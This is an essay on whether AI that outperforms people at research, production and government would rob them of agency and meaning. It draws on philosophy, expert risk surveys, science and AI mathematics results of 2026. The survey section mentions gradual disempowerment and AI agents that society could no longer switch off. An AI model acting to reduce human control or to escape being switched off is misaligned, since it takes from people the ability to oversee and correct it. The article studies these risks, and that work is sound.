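# Human agency and meaning when AI does the work of discovery, production and government

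## What the worry is and what its terms mean

Researchers count the loss of human agency and meaning among the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Unlike most of the other risks, it would come from AI working well. If AI systems learned to do research, produce goods and run public institutions better than people can, and did so safely and as instructed, people could be healthy, secure and rich and still have almost no part in shaping their world. A biologist who had worked on a disease for twenty years would be glad to see it cured, but would have contributed nothing to the cure. The worry is that a life made up largely of such experiences lacks something important, however comfortable it is.

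### The argument in steps

People who reject the worry often reject different parts of it, so it helps to set the parts out separately.

1. AI systems do discovery, production and government better than people do, and people use them for these things.
2. Human effort then makes no difference to the results.
3. An important part of human agency and of meaning in life depends on making such a difference.
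4. Nothing else fully replaces that part.
5. So people's lives lose something important, even amid plenty.

Premise 1 has two parts, capability and use, and the first can be true without the second. A country could own software that decides cases better than any judge and still keep its judges. Many of the proposals for keeping people in active roles, covered in a section near the end, would restrict the use of AI without limiting its capability.

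Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1. A worker who is worse than a machine at everything still adds to total output as long as machines are scarce or expensive. Highly productive countries trade with less productive ones for the same reason. Human effort makes no difference only if AI is so cheap and plentiful that adding a person gains nothing, or if the person gets in the way. The worry also assumes that AI is obedient, which means someone must give it instructions, and that person makes an enormous difference to the results. Premise 2 is therefore at best true of most people, perhaps nearly all of them, which raises the question of who keeps their agency. The sections on scientific knowledge, mathematicians and self-government test the first two premises in those fields.

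Premise 3 depends on what "making a difference" means. On a strict reading, a person makes a difference only if the result would not have come about without them. Few people ever meet that standard. Alfred Russel Wallace worked out natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, so biology would have had the theory anyway, yet hardly anyone concludes that Darwin's work was pointless. On a looser reading, a person makes a difference by doing part of the work that produced the result. This seems closer to what people care about, and it includes the nurse and the voter, who seldom change an outcome alone. But in the world the argument describes, people don't do the work either, so they make no difference on either reading. Evidence on premise 3 is in the sections on what work gives people besides income, on people who stopped working, and on whether results produced with AI are still human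 achievements.

The word "fully" matters in premise 4, because friendship, sport and prayer would all survive, and they might make up for most of what people lost, or for more than they lost. The conclusion is therefore modest, since lives in the rich automated world could still be better on the whole than lives now. The sections on a world where no effort is needed and on games and relationships test this premise. The section on skill and initiative is also relevant, because people who have let their abilities decline are badly placed to take up a replacement.

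This worry is separate from the dangers that dominate public discussion of AI, such as extinction, hostile takeover and loss of income. It supposes that everyone is alive and that people willingly hand work over to AI because they like the results. Loss of income is the easiest of these dangers to confuse with it. A translator who loses her job to software loses both her wage and her part in the work. A government can replace the wage with a monthly payment. The argument concerns what she still lacks after that, so it assumes throughout that everybody has enough. This assumption is optimistic, maybe wildly so. But someone who expects disobedient AI or mass poverty to come first can still ask whether the good outcome would be as good as it sounds.

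### Agency, autonomy, purpose and meaning

Agency is the capacity to form aims, act on them and make a difference to what happens. In the world the argument describes, people still form aims and act on them, but they no longer make a difference, at least in discovery, production and government.

Autonomy, as distinct from agency, means governing one's life by reasons and values that one accepts as one's own. A conscripted engineer who builds a bridge for an army she despises exercises plenty of agency but little autonomy. A patient who follows an AI system's treatment plan for reasons of her own keeps her autonomy, though she did none of the medical thinking. Evidence that people remain free to choose therefore does not show whether their choices have much effect.

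Philosophers also distinguish moral agents, who are responsible for what they do, from moral patients, whom others can wrong or benefit. Infants are moral patients but not yet moral agents. One way to put the fear is that adults would gradually become more like infants, well looked after and responsible for very little.

A purpose is an aim that gives a person reason to act and organizes their activities over time, such as raising a child or finishing a dictionary. Purposes can be trivial or vile. Meaning in life, which is whatever makes a life worth caring about beyond its pleasures, is a higher standard. It differs from the feeling that one's life has meaning, which a man who has devoted himself to a fraudulent healer may have strongly. If AI entertained people so well that they never lost this feeling, the worry would depend on whether meaning is more than the feeling.

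Philosophers disagree about what gives a life meaning. On subjective theories, a life has meaning if the person living it cares about what they do with it. In *Good and Evil* (1970), Richard Taylor imagined that the gods who condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone uphill forever had also given him a longing to roll stones. The labour would be the same, but on Taylor's view it would now have meaning for Sisyphus, and that is the kind of meaning that counts. If Taylor is right, people with nothing useful to do lose no meaning as long as they stay absorbed in something.

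Objective theories hold that some things are worth doing regardless of how anyone feels about them. Thaddeus Metz defends one in *Meaning in Life* (2013), arguing that people give their lives meaning by directing their reason towards the good, the true and the beautiful. The argument that AI threatens meaning is strongest on these theories, because medical research and scientific discovery are standard examples. But love and art count too, so losing that work to AI would not remove every source of meaning.

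Susan Wolf combines the two in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010). For her, meaning arises when a person loves something worthy of love and engages with it in a positive way. The contented Sisyphus lacks meaning because his task isn't worthy of love, as does a doctor who saves lives but is bored by the work. Wolf's view is hard to apply to the worry about AI because it is unclear what counts as engagement. A person who reads a machine's proof with delight loves something worthwhile, but reading it may not be enough if engagement requires contributing. Whether it does is close to the central question of premise 3.

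Religious theories hold that meaning comes from a person's relation to God or to something eternal, often from carrying out a purpose God has set. Automation need not affect that relation. Members of a contemplative order might welcome the free time, but believers who regard daily labour as a calling would have more to lose.

### How the risk got its name

This worry is older than computers. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes wrote that if humanity solved its economic problem, it would be "deprived of its traditional purpose". In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), the AI researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika listed "enfeeblement" as a hazard, meaning that people who delegate more and more to machines could lose the ability to govern themselves. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University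 of Louisville, listed "ikigai risk" alongside existential risk, in which everyone is dead, and suffering risk, in which everyone wishes they were dead. *Ikigai* is a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. Yampolskiy said people could lose it because machines would be more creative than they are and would do all the jobs. The same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a world where nobody needs to make an effort for any practical purpose "post-instrumental".

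The AI Risk Repository, a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories, including "loss of human agency and autonomy". This category covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. The possible consequences include "losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life trajectory", becoming cognitively enfeebled, and feeling disempowered. MIT's summary page *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* instead refers to AI potentially leaving people disempowered, which concerns their actual power rather than how they feel. The category therefore combines several concerns, but part of the worry falls under a separate category for the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort.

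*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to weigh the category against other AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote, and may revise their answers. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive research contributions, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Members rated only the risks they claimed to know about. The group that rated loss of human agency and autonomy had 127 members, making it one of the larger groups.

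Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as now, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

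The five most severe risks were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information, with average scores of 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-point scale. Loss of human agency was not among them. The panel judged that, even with pragmatic precautions in place, all 24 risks had at least a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Only five stayed above 10 percent, and loss of agency was not one of these, so the panel put its chance between 5 and 10 percent.

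Those percentages should be read with caution. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panellists are specialists in AI risk with no track record as forecasters, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

The scale covered ten areas of harm: physical injury, infrastructure, property, money, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, rights, democratic norms and privacy. An expert who foresaw millions of comfortable people with nothing to do could not record that directly as a harm. Some panellists linked such losses to harms the scale did cover. One wrote that people in certain industries may lose their sense of belonging and purpose, and counted this as a possible cause of self-harm. The researchers concede that panellists could picture the thresholds more easily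 for security risks than for gradual social change. The five-year horizon also made gradual harms less likely to rank high. A low ranking is therefore weak evidence that the loss of purpose would be small.

The panellists' comments are more informative than the ranking. One chose the category as a top concern because they expected it to be neglected until 2030, and those might be the only years in which people could avoid the worst cases. This expert imagined society depending so heavily on millions of AI agents that nobody could switch them off to find out what had gone wrong. Another cited gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over institutions that no longer rely on human work and consent. This panellist put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 10 percent, or 5 percent with precautions.

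Loss of human agency was the greatest worry among technology experts who answered in their own words in a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research centre at Elon University. The survey had 386 respondents, more than 160 of whom wrote detailed essays. Some 56 percent expected that AI, once it is significantly more advanced, will influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. The centre invited the respondents, so these percentages cannot be generalised to all experts. Perhaps the most useful result is that many essayists predicted most people will accept AI's influence passively and feel no need to resist it. If they are right, measures of discontent will not detect the loss of agency as it happens.

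Companies rarely mention this risk. In a companion study, *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of large listed companies for any acknowledgement of the same 24 risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination, 25 the devaluation of human creativity, and 4 the loss of human agency. All four were in the information sector. Managers may be aware of risks that their annual reports don't mention, and the sample leaves out developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed.

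### How much AI does in October 2026

As of October 2026 premise 1 is partly true, and the most striking evidence for it comes from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, though people supervised that work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to have an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Independent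 studies are less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan reported in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Use of AI is also uneven. US Census figures cited by Saeri and colleagues show that 42 percent of American companies with at least 250 employees were using AI in August 2026, up from 33 percent in January, compared with 22 percent of all businesses, and these figures count any use at all. There is even less evidence about public decisions. One member of the Delphi panel named court risk assessments, organ allocation and medical triage as decisions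 that AI already influences, which is well short of making them.

### Vallor's objection

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, thinks that talk of machines surpassing people does harm even before any machine does so. "Superhuman", she argues, means human and more so. Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely. Cheetahs outrun every human being, but nobody calls them superhuman. In her view, AI systems don't qualify either, because they feel nothing and have no sense of their place in the world. Calling them superhuman assumes that a human being is only a performer of tasks. She finds the same assumption in OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence by performance at "most economically valuable work". People who accept this picture come to see themselves as slow machines and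 to value their own agency less.

At a conference in September 2023, Vallor put the point to Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns of losing control to superhuman AI. He asked in reply whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. His website defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor replies in her essay that, by that standard, silicon superhumans have existed since the Second World War, when the British computer Colossus broke codes faster than people could.

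This is a persuasive objection to the word, but the numbered argument does not use it. Premise 1 requires only Bengio's comparison of results. Colossus is a good example of what premise 1 describes, because it had no inner life and still took over the part of codebreaking at which it was faster. A hospital choosing between a radiologist and a program will compare how many tumours each misses, and it will not keep the radiologist just because the program feels no grief. The mathematics results of 2026 have also made it harder to argue that current systems are limited in what they can produce because, as Vallor describes them, they generate expected language patterns.

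Her objection is stronger against premise 3. She observes that playing with one's child is intelligent behaviour but has no solution to optimise. Anyone who assumes that human worth lies chiefly in output will overestimate what people lose when machines produce more, and some statements of the worry seem to assume this. But the argument does not need that assumption. A citizen can want a say in the laws, and a physicist can want to know why something is so, without thinking of a market price, and both have something to lose if their part in the work disappears.

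Vallor also gives a reason to doubt premise 4. She cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann's observation that people often rediscover an activity just when a device has nearly replaced it. Cooking, for example, revived as a craft after the microwave oven arrived, and it now has more prestige than it did in the late twentieth century. The example is encouraging, but a home cook still produces something useful, a dinner that somebody eats, while people in the world the argument describes would no longer do so.

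## Scientific knowledge that no person understands

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined human scientists with nothing left to discover in "Catching crumbs from the table", a one-page story in *Nature*. It is written as an editorial in a journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Discoveries now come from "metahumans", whose parents had them genetically altered as embryos and who share findings through a neural link that ordinary brains cannot use. Journals for ordinary humans print translations that puzzle even their most brilliant readers. Some human scientists have quit. Others have taken up "hermeneutics", which involves deciphering metahuman publications, taking metahuman devices apart to work out the physics, and observing a metahuman particle collider from afar with a detector they don't understand either.

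Chiang's superior minds are altered people rather than computers, but his world otherwise closely fits the worry about AI, with an economy of abundance and no threat to anyone's survival. The fictional editor is cheerful, arguing that interpretation adds to human knowledge just as original research did, and that humans may notice uses for metahuman science that metahumans overlook. An essay in Nautilus makes a similar case about AI. If aliens landed with all the answers, scientists might spend generations learning from them, and the belief that God already knew the answers did not discourage early Western scientists. There would indeed be plenty to study, but deciphering advanced physics takes years of training in ordinary physics, and somebody would have to keep paying for that training after it stopped producing discoveries.

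### How people lose their part in research

The computer scientist Emmanuel Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares the arrival of AI in science to the move from workshops to factories. In the workshop model, a researcher chose a question, designed and ran the experiment, and interpreted the result. AI agents can take over these steps while the researcher supervises. The US Department of Energy plans to work this way across its national laboratories in the Genesis Mission, which it announced in late 2025. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within ten years.

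A supervisor still has a part in the work as long as she can follow it, but this gets harder as results arrive faster than anyone can read them. If people check everything, research can go no faster than they can, so there is a strong reason to let software do the checking too. This is already practical in mathematics. AI systems can now write proofs in Lean, a programming language that allows a computer to check every step. A theorem can therefore go from conjecture to certified result without anyone having followed the argument. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) predicts that certified proofs will become abundant while human understanding lags behind.

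Jeannot argues that training suffers next. If an AI system does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a university may sensibly hire fewer students and buy more computing power. Output rises at first, but later there are fewer trained scientists, and eventually too few know a field well enough to judge or correct the AI. Textbooks wouldn't fill the gap, because supervisors also pass on things nobody has written down, such as a feel for when a result is trustworthy. This is a plausible forecast, but Jeannot infers it from incentives rather than hiring figures.

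When no person understands a result, people have to rely on testimony. They know the result is true because a reliable source told them, much as a chess player trusts an engine's move because the engine wins. This can happen without anyone deciding to push people out of science.

People can make an opaque result understandable by translating it into human terms. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The same day, according to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and put it into ordinary mathematical language. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which one person turned an AI system's Lean proof of another Erdős problem into a conventional argument. But nobody could assign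 nine experts to every result if there were hundreds a month.

AI-written proofs may also give the translators poor material to work from. Mathematicians shorten proofs by establishing a general fact once and reusing it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how much of the available shortening formal proofs achieve. AI-written proofs achieved 31 percent, against 73 percent in mathlib, a library that human mathematicians built. Among proofs that call no automated tools, the gap was narrower, at 55 against 86 percent. A long proof isn't necessarily hard to understand, and developers could train systems to write shorter ones. But AI proofs currently make less use of the reusable steps that mathematicians could learn from.

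### Knowledge and understanding

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an extreme case, an oracle that answers any question correctly but doesn't explain its answers. It could provide a vaccine, a proof or the structure of a protein. People would use it, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. Someone would still have to choose the questions and decide what the answers meant, but nobody could explain why the vaccine worked or continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

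Whether science has lost anything in that world depends on what counts as scientific progress. Alexander Bird, in *What is Scientific Progress?* (2007), equates progress with the accumulation of scientific knowledge, and by that measure the oracle would advance science more than anything before it. Finnur Dellsén, in *Scientific Progress* (2016), argues that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more of the world. He takes grasping to include being able to anticipate what would happen if circumstances were different. People who consult the oracle are like someone who knows the height of a flagpole, the position of the sun and the length of the shadow, but can't work out the shadow's length from the other two facts. Even if a reliable informant told her that those two facts explain the shadow, she still couldn't give the explanation.

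Dellsén supports his view with cases where people gain knowledge without understanding, or understanding without knowledge. In one, births outside Berlin's hospitals rose along with the number of storks around the city. Learning this adds to knowledge, but hardly anyone would call it progress, because the link is a coincidence that explains and predicts nothing. In another, Albert Einstein showed in 1905 how the motion of molecules would explain the jittering of small particles in a liquid. Physicists still disputed whether molecules existed, and Einstein wrote that he knew too little about the observed jittering to be sure it was what he had described. On Dellsén's reading, Einstein established neither the theory nor the phenomenon, yet he obviously advanced physics.

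Bird's answer to some of this is that understanding is one kind of knowledge, because understanding an event means knowing what caused it. He does admit, as Dellsén reports, that counting the grains of sand on a beach would add to knowledge but contribute very little to progress. *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?* defends Bird and rejects Dellsén's criticisms.

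AI makes the disagreement practical. Suppose the oracle added that its vaccine works by blocking a certain protein. Everyone who heard this would understand why the vaccine works on Bird's definition, whereas Dellsén's also requires some idea of what would happen if the protein changed. A doctor facing a new strain would want to know that, but she could ask the oracle again. Dellsén's kind of understanding therefore makes a practical difference only when the oracle is wrong or unavailable, or when people want to judge its advice for themselves.

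His standard is also fairly easy to meet. He counts someone who can predict the weather from a range of barometer readings as partly understanding it, so a chemist who had learned which molecules an opaque model tends to select might partly understand them too. Heidari and Mohseni cite two philosophers who tie understanding more closely to people. Henk de Regt connects it to the skills of the scientists who have it, and Angela Potochnik argues that science aims at understanding for limited human minds. Scientists simplify partly to suit such minds. The ideal gas model, for instance, ignores collisions between molecules because they make no difference to much of what the model explains. An AI system that could track every collision wouldn't need the simplification, so its best theory of a gas might be more accurate but useless to a human reader.

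In *The Noetic Approach*, a later version of his view, Dellsén ties progress to whether research enables relevant members of society to understand better. A proof that nobody has read could then count as progress if somebody could learn from it. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) similarly holds that a proof no human mathematician can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are doing. More readers would therefore solve the problem of unread proofs, but not the problem of proofs that no human can understand.

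### A test for what to delegate

Heidari and Mohseni hold that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding", pursued in service of human ends. It is collective because no individual has to grasp everything, as long as people do so between them. It is durable only if each generation passes the ability on. They distinguish three dimensions. Comprehension is the ability to explain a claim, its assumptions, its methods and its limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge the claim and reject it if necessary. Capability retention means that the community could keep working without depending wholly on a particular AI system. A hospital's doctors have comprehension if they can explain how a diagnostic program works, but they lack the other two if they would never dare overrule the program and couldn't diagnose anyone without it.

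Heidari and Mohseni deliberately make the strong assumption that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They want an argument that would still hold as AI improves. Most guidance on AI in research is based on the flaws of current systems or on rules of integrity, and the part based on flaws will become outdated as the systems improve.

They offer three reasons why understanding matters. It is an achievement worth having for its own sake. It is also useful, because people who understand a system can notice when it fails and fix it. And a society that cannot contest or correct what it relies on does not really govern itself.

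The second reason is the most practical but also the most open to challenge. AI that has been right so far might go wrong in a new field, and an independent check needs people who understand the field. But Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason would weigh less if people could verify that AI was reliable and shared their aims. In a world where AI does what people ask, the case for human understanding depends mainly on the other two reasons. Self-government is a strong reason to understand medicines and power grids, whose failures people have to live with, but a weak reason to understand a theorem in number theory, which no citizen needs to contest. That leaves the value of understanding in itself, which is a good reason to study the theorem but not an obvious reason to delay its discovery.

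From these reasons the authors derive a two-part test for handing a research task to AI:

1. **Human understanding:** the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims independently, and must keep the skills to do so.
2. **Human direction:** accountable people must keep the judgments about which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

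How much work the test lets researchers give to AI depends on which part of the research produces understanding. In a systematic review, which gathers and compares all the studies on a question, researchers learn mainly from the comparison, so AI may find and screen the papers. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people she studies is the method, so putting AI in her place would change the research itself. Checking that results reproduce is the easiest task to delegate. Interpretation is among the hardest, and a named author must answer for each conclusion. Students should work without AI until they are competent. Nobody can see whether a scientist formed her own view before consulting AI, so Heidari and Mohseni would check whether she can defend the work without it in a talk or an oral examination.

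Heidari wrote the paper's thesis, outline and first draft without AI. She discloses that Claude then supplied the original wording of the central definition and the two-part test, identified four of the main objections, and drafted several passages from her points. This appears to meet the paper's rule on writing, which lets AI elaborate an argument that authors have already worked out and can defend. But in a definition the wording is most of the argument, and the paper accepts that fields like philosophy, where argument and prose are hard to separate, may restrict such help.

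One proposal uses two labels for results that people can't keep up with. A finding is "verified" when researchers have checked it by accepted methods, such as replication or a formal proof. It is "understood" when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. Researchers would state in their papers which label an AI-found result has and whether their arguments depend on results that nobody understands. Funders would pay people to turn verified findings into understood ones, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm. The share of a field's findings that are verified but not understood would then show roughly how much the field depends on AI.

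Even the first label requires some human understanding. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) points out that a proof checker guarantees that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement matches the question people had in mind. Somebody has to understand the question well enough to compare the two.

### The four-colour theorem

Since 1976, mathematicians have had a proof of the four-colour theorem that no person can check. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof in 1879 and Peter Guthrie Tait another in 1880. *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) recounts that each stood for 11 years before anyone noticed the mistake.

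Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by showing that there can be no smallest map needing five. They assembled a list of small arrangements of regions, called configurations, and showed that any such map must contain at least one of them. Then they showed that each configuration is "reducible", meaning that it cannot occur in such a map. The list had 1,482 configurations according to Aberdein's *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics*, though other accounts give 1,834. Aberdein explains that people could verify by hand that no map avoids the list, but that confirming the reducibility of every configuration was too much for them. A computer did that part, which took over a month of running time.

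Philosophers disagreed about what sort of knowledge the computer proof of the four-color theorem provided. Thomas Tymoczko wrote in 1979 that trusting the theorem meant trusting a machine to be reliable, as in a laboratory experiment, so mathematics had become partly empirical. Tyler Burge disagreed, and Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, side with him. They argue that the program did what Appel and Haken would have done themselves, only faster, and that Appel and Haken knew exactly how it worked. Relying on it was therefore like relying on one's memory of an earlier step in a proof. A neural network is different because nobody can say what method it follows. Duede and Davey think a transparent proof checker solves that problem, even when people can understand neither the network nor the proof.

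If they are right, AI threatens mathematical knowledge much less than it threatens understanding. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston interpreted the controversy as having little to do with doubts about the theorem. He thought people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the result was true. *Passages of Proof* quotes one complaint that the proof relied on an oracle, followed by "down with Oracles!"

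Heidari and Mohseni use the four-color theorem to answer the objection that science has always lost understanding. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. They reply that when one person stopped doing a task, the understanding usually passed to somebody else, such as a toolmaker or a specialist. Earlier tools also automated single steps, whereas AI can perform the whole cycle, including the criticism that would expose its errors. Appel and Haken's proof resembles the earlier cases because people designed its strategy and understood the program, but an AI proof may come with no strategy that any human understands.

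This reply shows that the new situation can differ in kind, but not how often it does. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes a 166-page OpenAI proof whose strategy the machine assembled from a human research programme. As far as is known, nobody has read all of it, though presumably someone could. The proof lies somewhere between Appel and Haken's proof and the oracle.

As of 2021, every known proof of the four-colour theorem required checking a large number of cases. Mathematicians can explain the strategy, defend it and criticize the program, so the theorem probably counts as understood. But the final answer to why four colours are enough is that a computer checked the cases. Some results may have no better explanation, however much funders spend looking for one. Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding comes in degrees, which a label with two values cannot record.

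### Experts, machine colleagues and lives

Another objection is that scientists already take most things on trust. A biologist relies on a statistician whose methods she couldn't reproduce, and the philosopher Jakob Ortmann argues that relying on AI likewise requires only that it has been shown to be reliable. Heidari and Mohseni answer that the biologist is trusting a person who understands the method and can be questioned about it, whereas if no human understands a result, there is a gap in the community's understanding. This is a good reply when the oracle doesn't explain its results, as theirs doesn't. It is weaker against AI that explains itself well, which could teach the biologist more statistics than her colleague ever would. Heidari and Mohseni agree that people can gain real understanding from a machine. The remaining obstacle is that people may lack the time or training to learn,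 which is more a problem of money and incentives than of philosophy.

If AI can explain and criticize scientific claims, perhaps it should count as a member of the scientific community, in which case the community still has the understanding that people lack. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, want to turn aims such as understanding and curiosity into objectives that a machine could pursue, without defining them in human terms. Heidari and Mohseni reply that science serves human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when humans have it. They add that current AI systems stake no reputation on their claims and cannot answer for those claims as members of the community do, but they accept that this could change.

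Their main reply comes close to assuming what it has to prove, since Krenn and Champion would question why the aim must be human. Someone who cares only that some mind understands the universe has no reason to accept the reply. It works much better as an answer to the worry about human agency. A physicist who wants to understand for herself why something is so doesn't get what she wants when a machine has the explanation.

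The paper also considers an AI that knows human values perfectly and could choose the research questions itself. It argues that people form their values partly by deliberating, so the AI's choice would not replace their deliberation, just as a correct forecast of an election would not replace the vote.

The hardest objection is that if AI working alone would cure a disease years sooner, people will die because research was slowed so that humans can keep up. Heidari and Mohseni point out that their framework allows the use of treatments that nobody understands. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. An AI-found drug that passes its trials could go to patients at once, labelled as verified, while scientists work out the mechanism.

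That removes most of the harm from waiting to use a discovery, but not the harm from making the discovery later. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and keeping humans able to follow the research delays the cure by six months, about 50,000 people die who would otherwise have lived. For such cases, the proposal includes an urgent-need track, which suspends the requirement of understanding while people keep control of the research's direction. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must decide democratically, the researchers must disclose the suspension, and the results must get priority for later explanation.

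The track suits a pandemic better than cancer or heart disease, which kill enormous numbers of people every year without being exceptional. Including these diseases could let much of medical research skip the work of understanding, while excluding them would harm patients through delay. Heidari and Mohseni admit that their replies don't remove this harm, since money spent explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent finding the next one. They think the value of understanding justifies it. Many patients might agree if the delay lasted weeks, but Heidari and Mohseni give no figure for how long would be too long.

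## Mathematicians after the AI proofs of 2026

Within a few months, AI systems solved many of the problems that mathematicians had organised their work around. Mathematics was the first field of discovery where this happened. Mathematicians responded with declarations, essays and short personal testimonies, which are some of the best evidence so far of how people feel when machines take over discovery.

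### The events of June to December

The first joint response, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), came on 2 June, about two weeks after the disproof of Erdős's conjecture on unit distances. A working group of 16 scholars had spent eight months on it, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The group warned of false proofs that look correct, models that fail to cite the work they draw on, companies that announce results by press release, and researchers who choose questions because AI can answer them. It asked mathematicians to disclose their tools and to keep credit and responsibility with people. It also explained that mathematics attracts AI companies because automatic proof checking gives developers almost unlimited feedback for training their models. Experimental sciences offer no comparable feedback, so AI may take over discovery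 there more slowly.

Over the summer AI systems refuted a series of conjectures. On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial maps can be reversed. On 1 August OpenAI reported solutions to ten long-open problems and put the computing cost at roughly $2,000. Benjamin Collas (2026) notes in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that this figure excludes the failed attempts and the cost of developing the model. Around this time a young mathematician described his despair in Kirwin Hampshire's *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, an essay that other writers soon discussed. The mathematician called the Leiden Declaration "a well-muffled scream" that avoided the real loss.

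On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Hours before the announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of hearing about their research and copying an approach they had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to their work. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing costs at 15 to 20 million dollars and traces the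 effort to rumours that Anthropic had already solved the problem.

Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). One of them, Terence Tao, posted it on his blog and regretted that they had not had time to consult more widely. The medallists argued that the solution of a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. They argued that a company that treats the problem as a benchmark can get the answer without any of this. More than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week.

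On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. It had given about 4,000 problems to a model that it neither named nor made public, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Most of the solutions took a single prompt each, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI*, so people contributed little beyond choosing the questions, and they may not have chosen all of them. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because these were very specific or ran against expert opinion. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

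About 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its own audit found it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects errors, some possibly serious, among the proofs that no computer has checked. Many of the papers are hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one expert found the paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

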